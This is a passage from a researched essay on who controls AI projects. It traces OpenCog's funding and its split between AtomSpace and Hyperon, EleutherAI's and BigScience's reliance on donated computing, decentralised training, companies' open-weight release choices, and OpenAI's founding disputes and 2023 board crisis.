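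Louie then said that the code had looked mostly empty in 2009 and contained comments about pieces that Novamente had yet to release. The developers acknowledged gradually adding code from closed projects but insisted that the core had always worked without it. Both accounts could be true, because the core could have compiled while lacking much of what a newcomer hoped to use. The developers apologised for their tone.

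Louie, a programmer willing to contribute, had never asked the developers for help. Everyone active seemed to be an employee or close to the team, so Louie assumed that contributing meant getting hired or joining the inner circle. The old barrier to joining had gone by then, and OpenCog had an open mailing list and a chat channel where developers helped people compile the code, but Louie hadn't noticed the channel.

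The question of what was open came up again in 2017 over the humanoid robot Sophia, whose maker, Hanson Robotics, sometimes used OpenCog in experiments. In *Openness of knowledge-base of Hanson robotics*, Bludov (2017) asked who would own what the robots learned. Vepstas answered that only some of the data behind Sophia's personality was public. Sophia's speeches for particular events were proprietary. Its knowledge of English and Russian grammar was public, but the robot hardly used it.

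Vepstas was more annoyed that people ignored what was already open. He said nobody outside Hanson Robotics' circle had downloaded the robot's older, open-source face and arm animations. When he published data, he had to nag even his own collaborators to download it. Mark Nuzz, another participant, asked whether people might want the data if it were easier to use. Vepstas lost his temper, but the question was reasonable, since ConceptNet was easy to build on and many outsiders used it. Nuzz also conceded that it was hard to contribute to OpenCog casually, which Dubrovsky had complained about nine years earlier.

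### Who paid for the work

By 2010 Goertzel believed he had a design for a human-level AGI. He thought the developers had implemented about 40 per cent of it, though not necessarily the most useful parts. Apart from the core, they had mostly built what Novamente, a private company, needed for its customers. Its contracts still largely determined what people worked on, although OpenCog's licence had been open for two years.

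Goertzel estimated that 33 people could build an AGI with roughly a toddler's abilities in about five years. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year. Including computers and an office, he put the five-year total at $25 million in the United States, or between $10 million and $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China. He had nearly certain funding for only a handful of people for two years, plus some graduate students in China and whatever work Novamente could pay for. He thought an impressive demonstration would persuade rich donors, but he needed their money to build the demonstration.

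| Date | People working on the system | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Up to 45 | Webmind |
| 2002 | 8 | Novamente, which also made data-mining products |
| 2008 | Two developers paid by the Singularity Institute, eleven students and some Novamente staff | The Singularity Institute, Google and Novamente |
| 2010–2011 | A handful full-time, plus students | A two-year grant in Hong Kong, a Chinese university and contracts |
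| 2020 | Probably 15 to 30 full-time | Several organisations, including Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET |

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) rated OpenCog as medium-sized, one size smaller than the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2017 survey had. The project may not have shrunk, though, because the newer survey defined the sizes differently.

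SingularityNET, which Goertzel launched in 2017, became one of OpenCog's main supporters. It aimed to create an online market where AI programs made by different people could work together. The market would use a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, so that no central company would have to run it. In 2020 SingularityNET had a nonprofit foundation and a commercial branch, and it used OpenCog's technology. Goertzel led both SingularityNET and OpenCog, so the new funding didn't make OpenCog less dependent on him.

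### Vepstas and Hyperon

In April 2021, in the *AGI Discussion Forum*, Goertzel (2021) announced a series of online discussions about OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of the system. Vepstas, who had spent years improving AtomSpace, asked what Hyperon was and was afraid that Goertzel would start again from scratch. He warned that rewriting a large program is usually a dire mistake, and that most of the exceptions are painful, expensive and years late.

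Vepstas explained that programmers routinely underestimate such work. When they estimate three to six months, he said, their managers secretly multiply the figure by two to four, and the executives above them double the result. By this rule, a project estimated at six months could take up to four years.

Goertzel wanted AtomSpace to run across many machines. Vepstas said it already could, because each copy could exchange knowledge with others and run searches on them. Adrian Borucki objected that this was only remote access, whereas in a distributed system 100 machines might each hold part of the knowledge, search it at the same time and combine their results. Vepstas thought a simple extra program could do this by sending a request to all the machines and collecting the answers.

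Goertzel admitted that he knew less about this part of the design than about most others. He promised that Hyperon's designers would seriously consider Vepstas's advice, but not that they would follow it. Vepstas thought they would ignore it, so he saw little reason to write a detailed criticism.

They went ahead with the rewrite. On the Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel said that several people had made the decision, but that Vepstas, OpenCog's lead developer, was not one of them. He thought a rewrite made sense because the world had changed and the team had learned a lot from its prototypes, not because the old system was bad. At the time of the interview, about three years after the decision, they were still rebuilding the infrastructure. Vepstas had been right that it would take a long time, although this doesn't show that the old code would have been adequate.

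*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) described the new system as mostly a rewrite from scratch that kept similar ideas about how a mind works. Vepstas was not among the paper's 14 authors. In May 2023, Goertzel asked him what to call the older version on the project's website, since "Classic" had begun as a bad joke about Coca-Cola. Vepstas (2023), in *OpenCog.org website*, proposed using "OpenCog Classic" only for parts that nobody maintained, and "OpenCog AtomSpace" for the code he was still developing. He also suggested running Hyperon on top of AtomSpace as a kind of insurance policy.

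OpenCog's GitHub page divides the code in much the same way. The table shows what had happened to five parts of the early release by 2024.

| Part | Purpose | Status by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AtomSpace | Stores knowledge and searches it | Active |
| CogServer | Originally ran and scheduled other programs; now handles networking | Active |
| Probabilistic Logic Networks | Draws conclusions from uncertain evidence | Original code abandoned |
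| MOSES | Improves small programs through simulated evolution | Original code abandoned; an unfinished AtomSpace version exists |
| RelEx | Analyses English sentences | Abandoned |

The list of abandoned code also includes OpenCog's systems for directing attention and for controlling Hanson's robots. But some of the ideas outlasted the programs. SingularityNET, for example, has written a new version of Probabilistic Logic Networks for Hyperon.

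The GitHub page invites programmers, scientists, companies and investors to contact one person, Vepstas. It also says that the project's commercial uses don't pay the bills. His online diary (Vepstas, 2025) shows that he was still discussing AtomSpace with others in October 2025. The older OpenCog seems to have survived the loss of its founder's attention, but it now depends heavily on Vepstas.

Goertzel remains in charge of the organisations behind Hyperon, as chief executive of both SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance. When it announced a release of its software, the alliance said no single company controlled the technology. Goertzel said the developers had produced much faster versions of AtomSpace and of MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, but that the framework still needed work.

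By late 2026 people outside the development team were using Hyperon too. SingularityNET was running two AI agents built on it, Max and Oma. Max had worked with about 60 AGI researchers since February, and Oma had been active since April in an online community of more than 8,000 people. The agents' public records are on GitHub. These figures suggest that Hyperon has an audience, but they don't measure how many people can maintain its code.

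Opening the code in 2008 didn't stop Goertzel and his colleagues from redirecting the project's money and staff against the lead developer's advice, but it let Vepstas keep working on the system they were leaving. If Novamente had owned all the code and kept it closed, he would have needed the company's permission.

### OpenCog and other AGI projects

OpenCog was like many other AGI projects in publishing its code and having a prominent leader. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 72 AGI projects that were active at some point between 2018 and 2020, and named an individual leader or founder for most of them. Thirty-three projects, or 46 per cent, had published at least some of their AGI code. Five more offered code on request, and the researchers found no code for the other 34.

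The share of projects with published code was 46 per cent in both 2017 and 2020, after the researchers revised the 2017 figures. The institute's 2017 survey had originally found published code for 25 of 45 projects, or 56 per cent. The 2020 survey also searched GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and many of the projects it added were private firms with closed code. Some of the added projects had already existed in 2017, and including them changed the earlier count to 32 of 70.

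Eleven of the 15 academic projects published code, compared with 14 of the 39 based in private companies. A project counted as open even if it had published only some of its code, so a company that released one small program could appear in the same category as OpenCog. The figures therefore don't show how many projects outsiders could have continued. They also don't show whether contributors had any say in the projects.

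Publishing code didn't guarantee that a project would last, either. The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020. The researchers who counted them thought this was mainly because leaders had left, often for other work in AI. They also found that a project at Singapore's defence research agency became inactive when its leader left, and one at the State University of New York at Buffalo when its leaders retired. OpenCog did better than these projects because Vepstas kept working on AtomSpace after Goertzel moved to Hyperon.

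In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had defined AGI, and compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, the model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenCog's successor, by contrast, is still mostly a tool for researchers.

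### Governance, funding or the design?

OpenCog probably lost some contributors because of how its leaders ran the project. Dubrovsky couldn't subscribe to the developers' list at first, and Louie thought that outsiders had no way to get involved. But Goertzel's closed project had also struggled to recruit people in 2002, because the ideas were hard and few people had enough free time. Better-organised volunteers might have improved the documentation and made installation easier, but it is much less likely that they would have produced an AGI.

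Lack of money did more damage. It left the developers dependent on contracts that often had little to do with AGI, and Goertzel never got the team he wanted in 2010, which was 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years. But Webmind had already employed up to 45 people for three years, or at most 135 person-years, and it didn't produce an AGI either, though its code was closed. Goertzel could fairly reply that Webmind was still working out a design, whereas the later team would have started with one, and that he came to think 45 people had been too many.

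His forecasts are a reason to doubt that money was the only problem. In 2002 he thought that eight people could finish and test Novamente within five years, a forecast that assumed only the team he already had. In 2010 he expected a toddler-like AGI about five years after funding arrived, but he didn't get the funding he asked for, so that forecast remains untested. Shapira's published outline of their 2026 debate, *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, gives Goertzel's estimate for AGI as 2029.

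The technical approach probably explains most of the difference between OpenCog and the leading AI models of 2026. OpenCog's developers tried to combine separate systems for logic, grammar, attention and learning. In 2017 Vepstas said Sophia had almost no knowledge of the outside world, though Goertzel thought Vepstas had described the robot's software too negatively. Large language models became far more capable by learning to predict text, without a separate system for grammar. SingularityNET's Omega agents now combine a language model with Hyperon's logic and memory, so even Goertzel's team has adopted part of the rival approach.

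Approach and funding are hard to separate, because training a large language model takes a lot of computing power. OpenCog's developers couldn't have paid for that in 2010 on a grant that supported a handful of people, and neither could a company with closed code and the same budget.

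## Volunteer research when the computers belong to someone else

When Ben Goertzel moved to Hyperon, Linas Vepstas could keep improving AtomSpace because he had the code and a computer to run it on. This would have been much harder if AtomSpace had been a large language model. Training one takes many processors working together for weeks or months, so a volunteer with all the code still needs permission from whoever owns them.

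### What a training run costs

The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2024 that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing leading AI models, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy the rest. Volunteers can save a project the salaries, but it would still need more than half of the money. The main cost of ordinary software is programmers' time, which volunteers can give.

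GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2022, took about 9 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. At the time, that much computing cost roughly $250,000 on the developer's own processors or $850,000 on rented ones. By July 2026 the most expensive training run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

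Those figures cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. Companies first pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that this earlier work costs more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though part of that pays for running models for customers.

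A group with a fixed budget also falls further behind each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. At those rates, the share of a leading training run that a fixed budget can buy shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 each year, or nearly 40 over three years.

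Reproducing an old model gets cheaper over time. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million in 2020, and Meta trained a model of the same size two years later for about $1.7 million. Volunteers can therefore hope to reproduce leading models some years later, if somebody lends them the computers.

### EleutherAI's borrowed processors

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described but not released. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. In a retrospective, the group wrote that it hadn't expected to get very far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic (EleutherAI, 2021).

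The volunteers got their first processors through Leahy, who still had free use of Google's AI chips from an earlier project. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training data either, so the volunteers assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and published it on New Year's Day 2021.

The next day EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. CoreWeave would lend the group enough processors to train a model as large as GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company publicly, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. EleutherAI had already planned to try the smaller version and publish the weights, and CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking what the group called Microsoft's monopoly.

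| Model | Released | Parameters | Main source of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave |

By mid-2021 EleutherAI had code that could train a model the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of processors delayed the hardware, and the group never trained one. Meta released its copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, after a core team of 11 people had worked on it for 78 days. Meta's engineers were also more experienced, so hardware doesn't explain the whole difference. EleutherAI's long training run for GPT-NeoX-20B crashed more than once because the volunteers, who had day jobs, forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model.

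CoreWeave benefited from its generosity. People could try GPT-NeoX-20B on GooseAI, a service that CoreWeave ran with the company Anlatan, a week before EleutherAI published the model's weights. CoreWeave advertised the service as costing up to 70 per cent less than OpenAI's equivalent. This was a mild form of influence, and it ended when the weights were released, because nobody, including CoreWeave, could take them back.

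### An open laboratory

EleutherAI's research was open in a way that OpenCog's had not been in 2008, when only members of the development team could subscribe to OpenCog's mailing list. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that anyone could join the group's server, read nearly every discussion and offer to help. A member who wanted to study something ran the first experiments alone, recruited others and then asked for time on the group's shared processors. Some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

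The group had no formal membership, so it had no list of people who could have voted. Volunteers chose their own projects, but they could carry out those that needed a lot of computing power only on processors that Google, CoreWeave or another donor had lent.

Openness also meant that other laboratories could take an idea from the server, finish the work faster and publish it without giving credit. EleutherAI decided to accept this. It had more trouble with volunteers who joined a project enthusiastically and then slowly stopped working on it, or delivered their part late. Phang and colleagues thought that, to keep succeeding, the group would need better ways to reward people.

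### What EleutherAI would not release

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. It planned to release a model like GPT-3 because, it argued, more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had come from the paper describing it, which showed how simple such a model was to build, and several well-funded groups were already building their own. It also argued that since GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, another model of that size probably wouldn't either, and that safety researchers needed the weights to study how it worked.

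By the same reasoning, EleutherAI said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. According to Leahy, the group also delayed or withheld some of its findings because they seemed dangerous.

This rule is workable for a group that follows others. It is less helpful for a model only slightly more capable than its predecessors, when nobody has yet seen the harm but the step looks small. EleutherAI never faced this decision with its language models because it couldn't borrow enough processors to overtake the leading companies. The policy was also hard to apply to conversation. Members could think carefully before releasing a model, but on a public server they had to rely on one another's discretion about everything else.

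### The founders leave

By 2022 EleutherAI's most experienced members could earn a great deal elsewhere. Leahy and Black co-founded Conjecture, which works on making AI do what people intend and officially launched that March. Gao went to OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had released GPT-J. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the EleutherAI members who had worked on generating images from text. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, a laboratory for training models with human feedback.

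Conjecture came partly from frustration with volunteer work. Leahy had found that people wouldn't do boring jobs they disliked unless somebody paid them, and he thought the hardest problems needed a more structured organisation. He also wanted more secrecy than an open server allowed. EleutherAI had been public by default, but Conjecture decided to keep its models private unless it made an exception. Leahy denied that he had changed his mind about open source, since EleutherAI had always weighed each release separately.

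From April to July 2022, hardly anyone led research at EleutherAI, and members sometimes wondered whether it was over. EleutherAI later described a vicious circle in which people left for more active places, which made the server quieter and gave others a reason to leave. This closely resembles Granovetter's model, in which each departure leaves too few colleagues for someone else to want to stay.

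Stella Biderman, who had worked with the group since its first year, revived it. She had offers from AI companies but didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI. She thought people came to the server to be near active research, so she began running her own project there in public and persuaded two other researchers, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to do the same. She also helped past and present contributors find money to work part-time, much of it with support from Stability AI.

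In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute. Leahy and Black formally stepped down, Leahy joined the board, and Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took over. When EleutherAI announced the change, more than twenty of its regular contributors were doing research full-time. It explained that most people could not keep up leading AI research while also working a forty-hour week.

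EleutherAI is a fairly good example of a volunteer AI project that outlived its founders' leadership. All three founders moved on to other work, though none broke off contact. The new leaders came from inside the group, as they had at Open Mind Common Sense. The open server helped, because the successors already knew the work and the code was public. But Biderman, like Leahy, had concluded that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. The group survived by paying them, and might not have if Biderman had accepted one of her job offers.

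### Smaller models and better records

The institute also changed its goals. GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest language model anyone could freely download when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was in a three-way tie for sixth. Bigger organisations were now releasing models, so EleutherAI could study those instead of racing to build its own.

Its Pythia models, released that December, were small for the time, at 19 million to 13 billion parameters. They were valuable because EleutherAI also published copies saved during training and the order in which the models had seen their data, so researchers could trace when a model learned or memorised something. Companies with trade secrets have little reason to do this kind of work, but a group with modest hardware can do it well.

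In June 2025 EleutherAI and a dozen or so partners released a successor to the Pile. They had spent two years collecting eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that automatic tools for identifying licences were so unreliable that people had to check much of the collection by hand. The partners then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, which did about as well as models of similar size and training that had used unlicensed text.

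The larger of the two training runs used 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It took about 8 × 10^22 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. That is close to the estimate for GPT-NeoX-20B three years earlier. Alibaba trained Qwen 3, which EleutherAI included in its comparison to show the state of the art, on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many.

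Volunteers still have a place. In August 2025 EleutherAI ran a summer research programme without a budget, expecting about 100 applications and receiving more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and although two projects stopped after the first week, 99 participants were still active at the end. That 70 per cent retention rate is good for unpaid work, but the programme was short and had mentors. It produced at least four conference workshop papers, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved. EleutherAI's *Research Notes* includes work from a second summer programme, in 2026, on the reliability of one method for putting a model's internal activity into words.

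As of late 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. The group may be smaller than in 2023, though that year's figure of more than twenty could include people paid by other organisations. The staff build datasets and tools, study how models learn, and look for safeguards that stay in place when somebody retrains an open-weight model. The Discord server is still public, but EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly observe. Newcomers who would once have joined a project informally are now directed to the summer programme.

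### BigScience and the French supercomputer

The French state gave BigScience access to the processors that EleutherAI lacked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project with two French public computing organisations. It ran as a year-long workshop from May 2021, with more than 1,000 researchers taking part. France supplied computing time worth over $3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The project produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 processors, and BigScience released the model in July 2022.

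A large collaboration could therefore train a model the size of GPT-3 once somebody provided the hardware. Many of the participants were academics or company researchers who could treat the project as part of their jobs, so it wasn't quite a volunteer project in EleutherAI's sense.

BigScience divided the work among about 30 working groups. Some found and cleaned text, and others designed the model, ran the training, tested the results or dealt with law and ethics. Each group had chairs and organised itself, and people could join several groups, which helped the groups share news.

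Participants could affect the result, for example by adding languages. The organisers began with a short list of widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. This gave influence to people willing to do the work, without a vote of the whole membership.

Other decisions depended on evidence and the supercomputer's schedule. BigScience had roughly a million processor-hours for the main run, enough for only one serious attempt, so the design group first trained much smaller models and compared the results. The supercomputer centre's deadline also limited how long the project's 1,000 participants could debate.

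Outsiders saw less of this than they would have at EleutherAI, which let anybody watch. Phang and colleagues write that BigScience coordinated on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that people needed an invitation to join. BigScience did have more formal ways than EleutherAI for participants to share decisions.

BLOOM was released under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). The licence lets people download, modify and share the model but forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who distributes a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Because of these restrictions, BLOOM isn't open source, although its weights are open. The restrictions are meant to keep some control over a model after release, but they work only if somebody notices a violation and is willing to go to court.

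BigScience's organisers had always meant it to end, so nobody had to replace its leaders. The weights remained available on Hugging Face's site. In 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode to build programming models in a similar way, and it released StarCoder the following year. EleutherAI gained several prominent contributors whom its members had met at BigScience, including Hailey Schoelkopf and Colin Raffel, who joined the institute's board.

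BigScience never trained a second model on the scale of BLOOM. Its participants kept the code, the weights and much of their knowledge, but their grant of computing time had ended. This was a reasonable way to finish a project with a single goal. Anyone who wanted BLOOM to keep up with newer models would have needed another supercomputer.

### Training on many owners' machines

Some developers try to avoid depending on one donor by pooling processors that belong to many people. The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the machines exchange the adjustments they have calculated and apply the average, so that the copies stay identical. Data centres have high-speed connections for this, but pooled machines rely on the internet, which is far slower.

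Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round the problem in 2023, called DiLoCo. It lets the copies drift apart for a while:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its own copy for up to several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Each works out how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
4. The system averages these differences, uses the result to update the shared model and sends everyone the new version.

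In tests, eight groups of processors that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps did about as well as groups that exchanged them at every step.

Machines training a model together spend more of their time calculating if they communicate less often and compress what they send. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and the adjustment to each takes up four bytes. A full set of adjustments is then 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. If each step takes 30 seconds to calculate, machines that communicate after every step spend only about 9 per cent of their time calculating. If they instead communicate once every 100 steps and compress each adjustment to one byte, they calculate for 3,000 seconds and then send data for 80. They then spend about 97 per cent of their time calculating and send 400 times less data.

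The company Prime Intellect used this combination to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, and released it in November 2024. Thirty providers contributed processors on three continents. Servers could join or leave during the run, and up to 14 took part at once. No single server owner could have ended the run by withdrawing, as the owner of Mindpixel's server ended that project.

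Covenant-72B, a larger model, followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part without asking permission, and software checked each contribution before accepting it. On standard tests, the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, five times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B but about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

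Few ordinary volunteers could have joined either run, because these methods require each participant to have hardware that can train a copy of the whole model, usually a server with eight expensive processors. Covenant's participants earned cryptocurrency for their contributions, so many were probably closer to investors than volunteers. Participants also supply little computing power in total. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 of Nvidia's H100 processors at a time, while the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

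Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a stronger model that it released in November 2025. The company used 512 processors and started from a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already trained.

Even when the machines belong to many people, a small team still chooses the model's design and data and writes the rules for accepting contributions. The machines' owners have some influence because they can withdraw their processors, but like suppliers, they don't make those decisions.

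### Companies that publish weights

Companies, rather than volunteers or public projects, now produce most of the best downloadable models, and outsiders have no say in what those companies train or release.

Epoch AI's table of models shows that companies are selective about which models' weights they release. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but two months later it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as an online service. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept closed. It had trained GPT-5 with an estimated 13 times as much computation. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for years, but it withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026.

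The company also decides when to release the weights. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Even at half a byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone who can't afford those has to rent them or pay a company to run the model.

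A company gives up control of the model copies it releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by different amounts depending on the test. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind across a broad range of abilities, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity, they were six to seven months behind in October 2026.

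The UK government's AI Security Institute also studied cybersecurity, and its results suggest the gap there has been closing. NDTV reports that the institute's estimate was about six to ten months for most of 2025, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the August estimate at four to seven months.

Open models may be somewhat further behind closed ones than the overall figure of four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons also leave out closed models that companies haven't yet released.

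Because the gap is only a few months, a volunteer can start from a far more capable model than anything EleutherAI could have trained in 2022. But the gap measures how far behind the open-weight companies are, and those companies have large budgets and their own or rented data centres. If they all stopped publishing weights, volunteers who wanted to train the next generation from scratch would again have to ask someone like CoreWeave or the French government for processors, and they would need thousands of times as much computing as EleutherAI did.

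## Can a founding promise prevent control by one person? OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its work, but it now keeps its best models closed. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded it in December 2015, partly because they feared that Google would be the only company with an AGI. By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Some of the founders' emails have become public, and Musk took the others to court, so there is unusually good evidence of what the founders intended and what anyone could do when the plan changed.

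### What the founders promised

MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's first statement of its aims. The founders wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and thought AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Some later quotations leave out "safely", which makes the promise sound less conditional than it was. In the press release, which Conn reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI said that having no financial obligations would help it concentrate on doing good.

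OpenAI also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents. Its certificate of incorporation committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate specified no licence or date and gave outsiders no right to demand the code.

In private, the founders soon planned to share less. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic who cited *Should AI Be Open?*, the essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Sutskever replied that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup."

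OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to the change. The exchange also supports a complaint against the company, because researchers who gave up money to join an open laboratory could not have known that its leaders already expected it to become less open. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, turned down offers of two to three times his market value so that he could join OpenAI, and a Google employee said he was willing to move largely because of its mission.

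### The argument over who would be in charge

By the middle of 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for an AGI. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI had received only $133 million by 2021. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, while Google DeepMind spent $442 million in total. The founders agreed they needed a for-profit company, then argued about who would run it.

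Musk wanted most of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. He wrote that he would be in control at first but that "this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

Sutskever and Brockman didn't want to rely on Musk giving up power later. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote on behalf of them both that Musk's plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whether or not he meant to use it. He reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, he asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he suggested making it part of Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that February.

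The founding purpose helped stop one person from taking over. It gave Sutskever and Brockman a reason to refuse Musk's terms, and Musk claimed to share that purpose. But it worked because Musk needed researchers who believed in it and could leave. If Sutskever and Brockman had accepted his terms, they would have had only his word that his control would be brief.

### The charter and the capped-profit company

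In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of its principles. It said its main duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It also expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, a view Sutskever had already held privately, and to share more work on safety and policy.

OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival met this description. The charter could guide a board that wanted to follow it, but it gave nobody outside the organisation a way to enforce it.

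OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019. It limited the first investors' profits to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said this structure would let it raise money from investors and offer staff a stake in the company, as its competitors did. Musk had told the others in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

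The nonprofit controlled the company that managed the business, so the nonprofit's board could overrule the executives and the investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and received no vote. Its licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

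OpenAI shared less as it grew. It offered GPT-3 as an online service in 2020, and in 2023 it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data. Sutskever said then that competition was a more pressing reason for this than safety. The argument for keeping dangerous code from careless developers would not justify secrecy meant mainly to stay ahead of competitors.

### When the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. Both men were directors, and the other four made the decision: Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

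Nobody had the formal power to overrule the four directors. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the processors to run it, so this was much like a threat to fork an open-source project. The board would have kept OpenAI's name and mission but almost none of its staff.

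Altman returned after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

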